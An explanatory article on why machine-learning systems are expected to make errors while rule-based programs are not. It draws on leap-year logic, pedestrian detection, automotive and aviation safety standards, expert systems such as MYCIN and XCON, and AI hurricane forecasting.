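# Why machine-learning systems cannot be expected to be fully accurate, compared with rule-based systems

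## How learned models and rule-based programs produce answers, and what accuracy means

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots all work this way. The people who build them expect some wrong answers and usually measure how many. Banks, however, treat a wrong total from the code that adds up an account as a bug that a programmer has to find and fix. Much of the argument over how far to trust machine learning is about whether this difference in expectation comes from learning itself or from the kinds of task people give it.

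A *learned model* is a function whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples. A *rule-based program* is software whose behaviour people specified explicitly, including ordinary code and expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Both take an input and return an output. The set of all inputs a system could receive is its *input space*.

### A task with a rule and a task without one

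Deciding whether a year is a leap year is a simple programming task. The US Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page gives the full rule in one sentence: years that divide evenly by 4 are leap years, except for century years that do not divide evenly by 400. So 1600 and 2000 were leap years, but 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not. The rule is a complete *specification*, meaning a statement of what output is correct for every allowed input. Anyone can check a program's answer against it by doing the division.

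A computer in a car may have to decide whether a camera picture shows a pedestrian. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each point of the image. A specification would have to state which grids show pedestrians and which do not, and nobody has managed to write one. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries starting from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". But a car must also avoid somebody in a wheelchair or sitting on the kerb, so the white paper considers using "person" instead, which then needs a definition too. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a definition of a pedestrian rests on other concepts, each of which must be defined before anyone can check it against an array of pixels, and no complete definition of those concepts exists either.

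A partial specification is still possible. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. They think the task of recognising pedestrians as a whole may be "inherently unspecifiable", because human categories seem to need examples as well as rules. People recognise pedestrians easily, but according to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), introspection does not reveal how we do such things in enough detail to write a program.

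### From a specification to a running program

For the leap-year task, a programmer turns the specification into steps that a computer can carry out in order:

1. If 400 divides the year, it is a leap year.
2. Otherwise, if 100 divides the year, it is not a leap year.
3. Otherwise, if 4 divides the year, it is a leap year.
4. Otherwise, it is not a leap year.

Further rules can use that conclusion. If the year is a leap year, February has 29 days; otherwise it has 28. If February has 29 days, 1 March is the 61st day of the year; otherwise it is the 60th. For the year 2000, step 1 applies, so February has 29 days and 1 March is day 61. For 1900, step 1 does not apply but step 2 does, so February has 28 days and 1 March is day 60. Expert systems chain rules together in much the same way, but they have far more rules and a general-purpose component, the inference engine, that selects the rules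 that apply to the facts.

A person can follow every step in such a chain and, in this case, can also show that the program is right for every year. The answer depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400, so checking 400 cases covers every year. Few real programs can be checked this completely, but people have this kind of case in mind when they say that a rule-based program can in principle be right every time.

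### From examples to a learned model

Nobody can write the pedestrian rule, so engineers collect a large set of images and label each one with its correct category. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how a model learns from such a set. The model takes in an image and produces a score for every category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to have the highest score. The training procedure measures how far the scores are from the desired ones and adjusts numbers in the model, called weights, to reduce the difference. A typical system already had hundreds of millions of weights in 2015.

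The *loss* measures how far the model's score is from the right one. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.3 to a picture that contains a pedestrian, when the right score is 1. If the loss is the square of the gap, it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The training procedure calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The same picture might now score 0.35, with a loss of about 0.42. A change that helps with one picture can hurt with another, so the procedure goes through a large collection of pictures many times and arrives at a compromise, a set of weights that keeps the loss low across the whole collection.

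A low loss on those pictures does not guarantee that a model will be accurate on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict, from colour and softness, whether a papaya will taste good. One possible predictor stores every papaya tasted so far, returns the recorded verdict for any papaya on the list, and answers "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on the examples it learned from, but in the book's setting, where half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong half the time on new ones. This failure is called overfitting.

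Engineers guard against it by keeping some labelled examples out of training. Once the weights are final, they run the model on this held-out *test set* and count the mistakes.

Engineers never have a document that states what the weights should be. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls this lack of a design specification essential and unavoidable, since the purpose of training is to find numbers that engineers could not set by hand. The training data has to serve as an indirect specification instead, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* likewise counts the dataset as part of the specification. Unlike the leap-year sentence, which covers every year, a collection of pictures covers only the pictures in it, however large it is. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set is therefore always incomplete. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building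 Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies of practitioners and found complaints that learned models are hard to test and debug because there is no specification to test against.

### True error and test error

How often is a system wrong? The definition that Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets out for aircraft applications works for both kinds of system. Write *f* for the system, *x* for an input from the input space *X*, and *y* for the correct output. The system is correct in the full sense if *f(x)* = *y* for every *x* in *X*. If it falls short of that, its *true error* is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from the conditions in which people use it:

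$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\,\Pr(x)$$

The bracket is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the system gets wrong.

The probability here describes the arrival of inputs. It does not mean that the model wavers. Pai notes that a model which has stopped learning is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output, so a picture that it gets wrong today it will also get wrong tomorrow. (Chatbots usually add a random draw when they produce each word, and for them the probability has to cover that draw too.)

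A program's true error depends on the conditions of use as well as the code. Suppose a programmer remembers only that every fourth year is a leap year. The true calendar has 97 leap years in 400 and this shortcut gives 100, so it is wrong on three years in every 400. If all years are equally likely, its true error is 0.75%. If the program only handles dates between 1901 and 2099, its true error is zero, because the one century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year. If it only handles records from 1900, it is wrong every time. The code is the same in each case, so an error figure means little without the conditions of use.

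One can calculate this sum exactly for leap years but not for pedestrians, since nobody has a list of all possible street scenes with the right answer to each and how often it occurs. Pai states that the error on unseen inputs cannot be calculated exactly. The available substitute is the *test error*, the share of a finite set of held-out examples that the system gets wrong. If a model misjudges 120 of 10,000 held-out pictures, its test error is 1.2%, which serves as the estimate of its true error.

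The estimate can mislead even when the counting is correct. A different 10,000 pictures would have given a somewhat different figure, and Salay and colleagues stress that the guarantee on such an estimate is only statistical. They add that even a perfectly accurate figure describes an infinite sequence of inputs, whereas a real car meets a finite number and may do better or worse than the figure. The larger risk is that the test examples come from the wrong conditions. Someone who tests the every-fourth-year shortcut on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 will find no errors, but the program will still be wrong for 2100.

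The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. A learned component fails by giving an incorrect output for some input, and Salay and colleagues observe that most failures of ordinary software take the same form. Engineers nevertheless treat the two differently. According to Pai, the guidelines for civil aviation software deliberately omit failure probabilities. They require a rigorous development process that finds and corrects errors, and numerical targets apply only to hardware. He expects regulators to ask for both the process and numerical targets for learned components. In his example, a system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign, and its sign-detecting component is allowed two failures in 10,000 flights.

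### What people mean by "accurate"

Most published accuracy figures are averages. The model with 120 errors in 10,000 pictures is 98.8% accurate on average, and for many purposes that figure is enough. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular picture. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) starts from the premise that training can support a guarantee about average performance over inputs like those in the data, but not about the single case in front of the user. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that a model with a low expected error can still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. The average would be the same whether the 120 errors were a random scatter of blurred images or all pictures of people in dark coats at night. Salay and colleagues warn that dangerous situations tend to be rare, so the training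 data may contain few of them, and an average over ordinary traffic gives them little weight.

A stricter meaning is worst-case accuracy, which requires no errors on any allowed input. A single wrong answer refutes the claim, however rarely that input occurs. The claim also depends on which inputs are allowed. Goodfellow and Papernot argue in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that anyone verifying a model must first define the set of legal inputs. They note that even compilers, which translate code for the machine, have inputs for which their behaviour is undefined. A leap-year program also needs its inputs defined. The Gregorian rule dates from 1582, and under the earlier Julian calendar every fourth year was a leap year. Whether 1500 was a leap year depends on the calendar, so a careful specification either names the calendar or excludes the year.

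People also call a system accurate when it conforms to its specification. This standard can hardly be applied to the pedestrian model, except on the small parts of its task that can be specified, such as the height limit. It is the usual standard for rule-based programs, but a program can meet its specification and still give a false answer.

Microsoft Excel shows how these meanings can differ. Excel stores each date as a count of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel adopted the mistake so that users could move their worksheets between the two programs. Excel's calendar therefore includes 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and 1 March 1900 is day 61 where the rules above give 60. Excel handles every other year correctly,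 including 2100. Its weekday function is one day off for dates before 1 March 1900, so it gives Sunday for 1 January 1900, which was a Monday.

On average, the weekday function is very accurate. The format covers nearly three million days, up to 31 December 9999, and the function is wrong on 59 real dates, or about one in 50,000. In the worst case it fails, because the program accepts those 59 dates as input. Yet it conforms perfectly to its specification, because the specification contains the mistake. The standard for the file format, as copied in docx4java's *Date Representation*, requires that software using this date system "shall treat 1900 as though it was a leap year" and that the weekday function return the day before the correct one on those dates, so a program that returned the correct day would violate the standard.

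The committee behind the standard kept the leap year error deliberately. Microsoft's *SpreadsheetML Dates* defends the choice on the ground that a correction would shift almost every stored date by a day, with billions of existing spreadsheet files at risk. For example, a formula that checks whether today is day 39013, meaning 23 October 2006, would trigger on the wrong date. A later draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Office Open XML File Formats* (2012), drops the error from the main part of the standard, but documents in the format meant for migrating old files "must always exhibit the leap year bug".

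## Three views on whether learned models must make errors

Excel still treats 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft chose to keep the error, and a programmer could remove it by changing one rule. When a pedestrian detector misses somebody in a dark coat, no single line of code is at fault. Engineers usually collect more pictures and retrain the model, which may fix that case but cause an error in another. Many safety engineers conclude that a learned model will always make some errors. Other researchers attribute the errors to the task, which no rule-based program could do perfectly either. A third group thinks engineers can make the errors rare enough, or catch them early enough, for the model's intended use.

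### The safety engineer's case

Engineers certify ordinary car software against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements into a design and then into code (the left arm of the V), and then test each stage against the matching specification (the right arm). An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps prevent. Salay and colleagues, following a 2012 analysis by Spanfelner and colleagues, point out that this process relies on a full specification of how each component should behave.

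A learned model has a training set instead. Training does not count as verification, because a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its own examples, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Engineers can show that a component is correct only by comparing it with a complete specification.
2. A learned model has a training set in place of a specification, and the set contains only some of the inputs that the model will meet.
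3. Its behaviour on all other inputs is uncertain. The set may be unrepresentative, the model may have picked up accidental details of it, and dangerous cases are often rare in it.
4. Neither inspection nor testing removes this uncertainty. People cannot read the model's knowledge off its weights, retraining can produce a very different model, and a test gives only a statistical estimate of the error rate.
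5. Engineers must therefore assume that the model will fail periodically, and design the rest of the system to cope.

Some kinds of model are harder to inspect than others, a problem Salay and colleagues call non-transparency. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, the parts stand for things people can name, such as temperature and type of precipitation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weights, and these parts have no such labels.

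Retraining is a problem because of what they call instability. The training procedure searches for weights that no small change would improve, and many different sets of weights meet this condition. Two training runs on the same examples can produce models that behave alike but have quite different weights. An engineer who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore cannot identify the part that changed, and cannot simply reuse the old model's safety assessment.

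Felderer and Ramler (2021) write in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* that people accept such systems as inherently "defective". A system with 99% accuracy fails in about one run out of a hundred. Conventional quality assurance treats every deviation from the expected output as a defect to fix, so it has no obvious way to pass such a system.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* arrives at much the same position by listing four things that learned models lack:

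- **Requirements specification.** Developers usually split one pool of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts resemble each other, but nobody has stated how either relates to the conditions of use.
- **Design specification.** Training sets the weights, so no designer can say beforehand what they should be.
- **Interpretability.** Engineers can record the activity inside a model without understanding it.
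- **Robustness.** Noise too slight for a person to notice can lead a model to a confident wrong answer.

The study then checked how far these gaps damage an existing quality standard for software, known as SQuaRE. The standard builds its scores from 366 countable quantities, such as the number of failures in a period of operation. Combining each quantity with each of the four gaps gives 1,464 pairs, and the study found a problem in only 20. Eight of those come from missing requirements and seven from poor robustness. The number is small, but the affected pairs include the measure of whether the software is correct:

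$$X = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$$

Here *A* is the number of incorrect functions and *B* is the number of functions considered. A program with 50 functions, two of them incorrect, scores 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can say what *B* is. Detecting pedestrians might count as one function, or as hundreds if people with umbrellas, people with bags and elderly people each count separately. *A* is just as uncertain, because a slight change to a picture can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

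Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest dividing the data by type of pedestrian and weather, scoring each part, and giving each score a measure of uncertainty. They include the uncertainty because learned components normally do not reach 100% accuracy, even on a narrowly defined part of the task.

### What these engineers recommend

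Salay and colleagues would still allow learned models in cars, depending on the task. In their view, the standard can require conventional programming where engineers can specify a function completely. Where they cannot, as in perception, the standard should require only partial specifications, along with rules about what the training set has to cover.

They doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for the most safety-critical functions. They cite the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of cases as more conditions vary. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. So they want the surrounding system to tolerate faults. It could run several pedestrian recognisers, built from different models and training sets, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. It could also use a "safety envelope",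 which limits the model to a set of actions known to be safe.

They also advise against end-to-end learning, in which one model turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because it leaves assessors no stable components to examine. Even for separate learned components, they judge that about 40% of the techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply at all. For example, one technique forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, but a learned model has no variable names.

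*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* puts more weight on the test data and proposes designing it as a deliberate statement of requirements. In its example, engineers first state how often each condition occurs, with 60% of driving by day and 40% by night, and fine and rainy weather listed separately. They then require the model to recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night, allowing it to mistake the other 10% and 15% for vehicles. If pedestrians are split between day and night in the same proportions as driving, a model that just meets these requirements recognises 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% = 88% of them. The numbers are only illustrative, but a requirement of this form explicitly allows some errors. The study therefore also recommends rule-based safeguards around the model.

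### How standards for cars and aircraft take this up

In 2024, seven years after Salay and colleagues asked for changes to the car standard ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a supplement, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as built but are not good enough for some situations. A missed pedestrian normally falls under ISO 21448, because the detector's code is running as intended. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers what ISO calls "output insufficiencies", as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors.

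ISO/PAS 8800 aims for an acceptably low residual risk and does not demand an error-free model. ISO's introduction to the document states that detailed requirements for reaching this goal are not possible because uses vary widely and the field changes quickly. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to evidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the material from which engineers should derive their safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. This material includes the definition of the input space and the insufficiencies found during operation, so errors on the road feed back into the requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers retraining and re-approving a model already in use.

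Other researchers find gaps in ISO/PAS 8800. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a driver stands ready to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for large language models used in vehicles.

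ISO is at an early stage of replacing the 2024 document, which remains the published version until the new parts appear. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October it registered two parts of a successor, this time as a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technique. Later parts will cover methods such as machine learning in more detail.

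Aviation has no finished equivalent. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the committee's concerns about existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard to US regulators, summarises those concerns in terms close to the four gaps above. People design conventional avionics software for other people to understand, and assessors can trace its source code to functional requirements, whereas the low-level design of a learned model is produced by the machine and cannot be directly understood or traced by people.

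The draft handles the resulting uncertainty partly by limiting its own scope. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, so nobody could use it for a component whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also calls a deployed model either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that a model meets its thresholds, accepted errors included, rather than that it is right on every input.

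The committee has missed its schedule. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the plan that August was to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, while describing it as the first international standard of its kind. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is odd because the draft covers frozen models, and these are deterministic.

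The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations in parallel. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and accepted comments until March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

### The case that the task is to blame

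So far the standard of comparison has been a fully specified program, such as the leap-year calculator. A second group of arguments holds that this flatters rules, because people reach for machine learning mainly when they have no complete specification to program from:

1. A rule-based program can be right every time only if somebody can state the right output for every allowed input.
2. For many tasks that people give to learned models, nobody can state this, and perhaps nobody ever could.
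3. A rule-based program for such a task would have to use an incomplete definition, and it would go wrong wherever the definition did.
4. The open world also produces situations that no developer foresaw, whichever way the developer built the system.
5. The errors therefore come from the task. Comparing a learned pedestrian detector with a payroll program compares two tasks and reveals little about the two techniques.

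Suppose a programmer defines a pedestrian as an upright shape between two and nine feet tall that moves at walking pace. The program could apply this definition correctly and still overlook a man sitting on the kerb, and it might stop the car for a mannequin on a moving trolley. The programmer can add a rule for each case but cannot know when the list of rules is complete.

Salay and colleagues supply most of the safety engineer's case and the main support for the second premise. They take the suggestion that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" from Spanfelner and colleagues and connect it with psychological research on how people categorise things. They infer that a function that must recognise human categories may require learning.

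*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) locates the difficulty in specifying what the system should detect. Engineers can state mathematically that small disturbances of a picture should not change the output. They also want the system to detect all the objects that matter for driving decisions, and only those, but they can express that requirement only through the training data, and it is unclear how anyone could write it in a formal language. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described the same situation, saying that the team had high-level measures of safety, performance and comfort, but that these were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

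*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes a looser idea of specification that might cover perception. Such a specification would need a formally defined meaning, and a computer would have to be able to draw inferences from it, but it would not have to use everyday concepts such as "person" or "leg". One candidate is the deformable part model, which researchers have used to detect pedestrians. It represents an object as an arrangement of parts that can shift relative to each other. If such a specification proved complete, the second premise would be false for that task.

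*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. Nolte, Salem and colleagues, who come from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, argue that standards and research separate AI problems too sharply from other safety problems. An automated car has to act in a world that its developers know incompletely, and it perceives that world through noisy sensors with a limited field of view. Developers can reduce the resulting risk but never eliminate it, however they implement the system. Other researchers present the need to define the input space carefully as a requirement of AI, but in their view it applies to any system that operates in the open world. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* concedes that the open environment is a problem not directly related to machine learning.

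Nolte and colleagues do treat some problems as specific to learned models. Questions about labels and about how well a dataset covers the input space arise only with learning. They say the same of the difficulty of understanding models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, and of the large changes in output that small changes in input can cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* draws a similar distinction. Its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the technology, but learned components need extra care over problems such as overfitting.

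Even the line between the two kinds of system is uncertain in law and standards. Nolte and colleagues observe that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could fall under the European Union's legal definition of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI more narrowly. In their reading, its definition includes expert systems that draw logical inferences from a knowledge base but excludes programs that only apply predefined rules. The latest version of EASA's AI guidance, released for comment in 2026, covers additional kinds of learning as well as symbolic AI, which includes expert systems.

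### The case that engineers can reduce, avoid or catch the errors

Neither argument so far gives a number for the error that must remain. Some researchers and engineers take the size of the error to be a matter of engineering effort, and they point out that a wrong output does harm only if something acts on it. Put together, their reasons make this argument:

1. A large enough model can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as anyone likes, so learning does not come with a fixed minimum error.
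2. More data, better training and combinations of several models bring error rates down.
3. A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, and declining is not a wrong answer.
4. People can write rules that expose many wrong outputs, even for a task that they could not program as a whole.
5. Engineers can therefore make the errors that reach the user as rare as the application demands.

Nolte and colleagues state the approximation result in the first premise and call it the core strength of machine learning. The result holds given a suitable design, enough parameters and sufficient training. It shows that good weights exist, but does not show that a training procedure can find them from a limited set of examples.

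Combining models can make errors rarer because their error rates multiply if they fail independently. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* described running several detection algorithms in parallel and thought it very unlikely that all of them would miss the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. With a third such detector, all three would miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But if all three have trouble with dark coats at night, the combined rate could stay close to one in 100. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* raises this objection and adds that engineers generally do not know a trained model's weaknesses well enough to tell whether a second model shares them.

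Abstention, or declining to answer, can make a model more accurate on the questions it answers, but it then answers fewer of them. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which misjudges 120 of 10,000 pictures, also attaches a confidence score to each answer. If 110 of the errors fall among the 500 pictures with the lowest scores, the model can decline those 500 and make only 10 errors on the other 9,500. Its error rate on the pictures it answers drops from 1.2% to about 0.1%. However, it also withholds 390 correct answers, and in a car something else has to take over each time the model declines, perhaps by slowing down or alerting the driver.

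*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) builds on the fourth premise and presents a monitoring framework called FAME. A silent failure is a wrong output with no error message. Engineers using FAME write a safety goal as a formal specification. While the system runs, a monitor compares its behaviour with the specification, records a verdict, and puts the system into a safe state if it finds a violation. A hypothetical rule is that a pedestrian who has been in plain view for two seconds cannot vanish from one camera frame to the next. A program can check that rule without a definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

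Under ISO 26262, the engineers can present the monitor as the safety mechanism and base the safety case on it, so they don't have to show that the opaque model is always right. *Taming Silent Failures* accepts that models will keep making mistakes, including on unfamiliar inputs, and claims that a system containing such a model can still meet its safety goals.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* takes a related approach to language models. A carmaker that buys such a model often cannot inspect its internal workings. The paper treats value alignment, roughly whether a model's behaviour fits human values, as a problem that arises with the supplier but that the carmaker can mitigate with its own measures. Its safety argument for late steering responses relies on two specific controls on that hazard. The paper is more cautious than the conclusion above because it also finds current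 solutions incomplete.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on six questions:

1. **How accurate are rule-based programs?** The safety engineer's case uses well-specified software as its benchmark. Those who blame the task expect rules to do much worse elsewhere, and the record of expert systems is one place to check.
2. **Does learning from limited data always leave some error?** Approximation results show that good weights exist, but training has only a sample of cases to find them with. Theorems on hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements by language models, bear on the same point.
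3. **Can testing show that a model is accurate enough?** An error rate that engineers can lower is of little use for certification if they cannot measure it, and rare dangerous cases are the hardest to measure.
4. **Must small changes in the input be able to change the output?** Nolte and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the same nonlinearity that makes learned models powerful. If they are right, better training may not remove it.
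5. **Does it matter that nobody can read how a model decides?** Salay and colleagues treat opacity as an obstacle to assurance, whereas a monitor in the style of FAME is meant to make the system safe without anyone reading the model.
6. **Can proofs and rule-based checkers remove the remaining errors?** A checker needs a specification of its own. Proof checkers have one for mathematics, but a street scene may allow only partial rules such as a limit on height.

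## How accurate rule-based programs are

Expert systems are a good test of how well rules work when a task has no complete specification. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. Doctors often have to choose the drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism, and even specialists disagree about what to prescribe.

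*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with people on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

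| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

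The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and ten cases are too few to show which was better. MYCIN's 65% also reflects disagreement among the raters. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight raters had chosen penicillin themselves, while the other four had added a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. A plainer test is whether the drugs would have worked against the organism the patient turned out to have. MYCIN passed this test in all ten cases, as did three of the faculty specialists.

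So hand-written rules can match specialists on a task that nobody has fully specified. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to thoroughness, because once someone has entered a rare disease, the program checks for it every time, whereas a doctor may not think of it. But "right every time" has no clear meaning here, since the experts who would define the right answer disagree about it.

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, a rule-based program, to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. A typical machine had about 90 components, and many rules governed which could be combined. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* records that DEC first tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%. If that range held throughout, between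 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained a mistake. DEC tolerated this known error rate, much as users of machine-learning models do, and estimated that the program saved it $25 million a year.

Keeping XCON at that level took constant work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that the program had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON's performance was still satisfactory, but changes were becoming harder to make, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language.

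### Why the rules multiply

The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1, an expert system for interpreting thyroid tests, ran into similar trouble over several years. Compton and Jansen traced it to the way experts answer questions. Experts justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context in which they are asked. It is accurate in that context but can fail when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

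Suppose an expert sees a report with high TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and low thyroxine, which the thyroid produces. The expert says these levels mean an underactive thyroid, and the engineer writes that down as a rule. A month later, the same pattern appears in a patient who already takes thyroxine tablets, and the expert says the dose is too low. The expert had not mentioned tablets the first time because nobody had reason to think of them. The engineer now needs to add an exception to the rule, and may later need an exception to that exception for a patient who started the tablets only last week.

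Common exceptions turn up early, so each further gain in accuracy tends to need more rules than the last. If a system is right in 96% of cases and each remaining exception occurs once in 1,000 cases, 30 new rules will bring it to 99%. If each exception occurs once in 10,000 cases, the same gain takes 300 rules, and the engineers will see 10,000 cases on average before any particular exception appears.

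In a flat list of rules, a new exception written for one patient may also change the conclusion for another, so a careful engineer has to look for conflicts. A list of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and XCON's 6,200 rules have more than 19 million.

Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, attaches each correction to the rule that went wrong. The correction applies only to cases that reached that rule, so the engineer can ignore all the others. An exception about thyroxine tablets, attached to the rule for an underactive thyroid, cannot affect a patient whose hormone levels are normal. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* describes the method as coming directly from experience with GARVAN-ES1. The method's main success was PEIRS, which added clinical comments to laboratory reports and went into routine use with about 200 rules.

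Ripple-down rules make a rule base easier to correct, but they do not make it complete. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes a warning whenever a case differs from all earlier ones, so that nobody has to write rules for cases that hardly ever occur. Such a warning is a form of abstention for a rule-based program. Much like engineers who train a model, engineers who work this way correct the system on the cases that have arrived and do not know how it will do on the rest.

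### Equations against examples in hurricane forecasting

Most expert systems predate modern machine learning, so their record does not show which approach would be more accurate today. Hurricane forecasting allows a current comparison, because forecasters run both kinds of program on the same storms and later measure how far off each one was.

Traditional weather models are rule-based programs. People wrote down the equations that govern moving air and heat, and a supercomputer solves them, starting from current measurements. Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August, reports that in a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier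 models. That much progress had previously taken about a decade.

The model has also done well on live storms. In September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and had beaten the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30% at five days. Those forecasts are a demanding benchmark because the center's specialists weigh several models and add their own judgement. The data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of DeepMind's paper. The ranking was the same for the whole 2025 Atlantic season, with DeepMind's model first and the official forecast second, according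 to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

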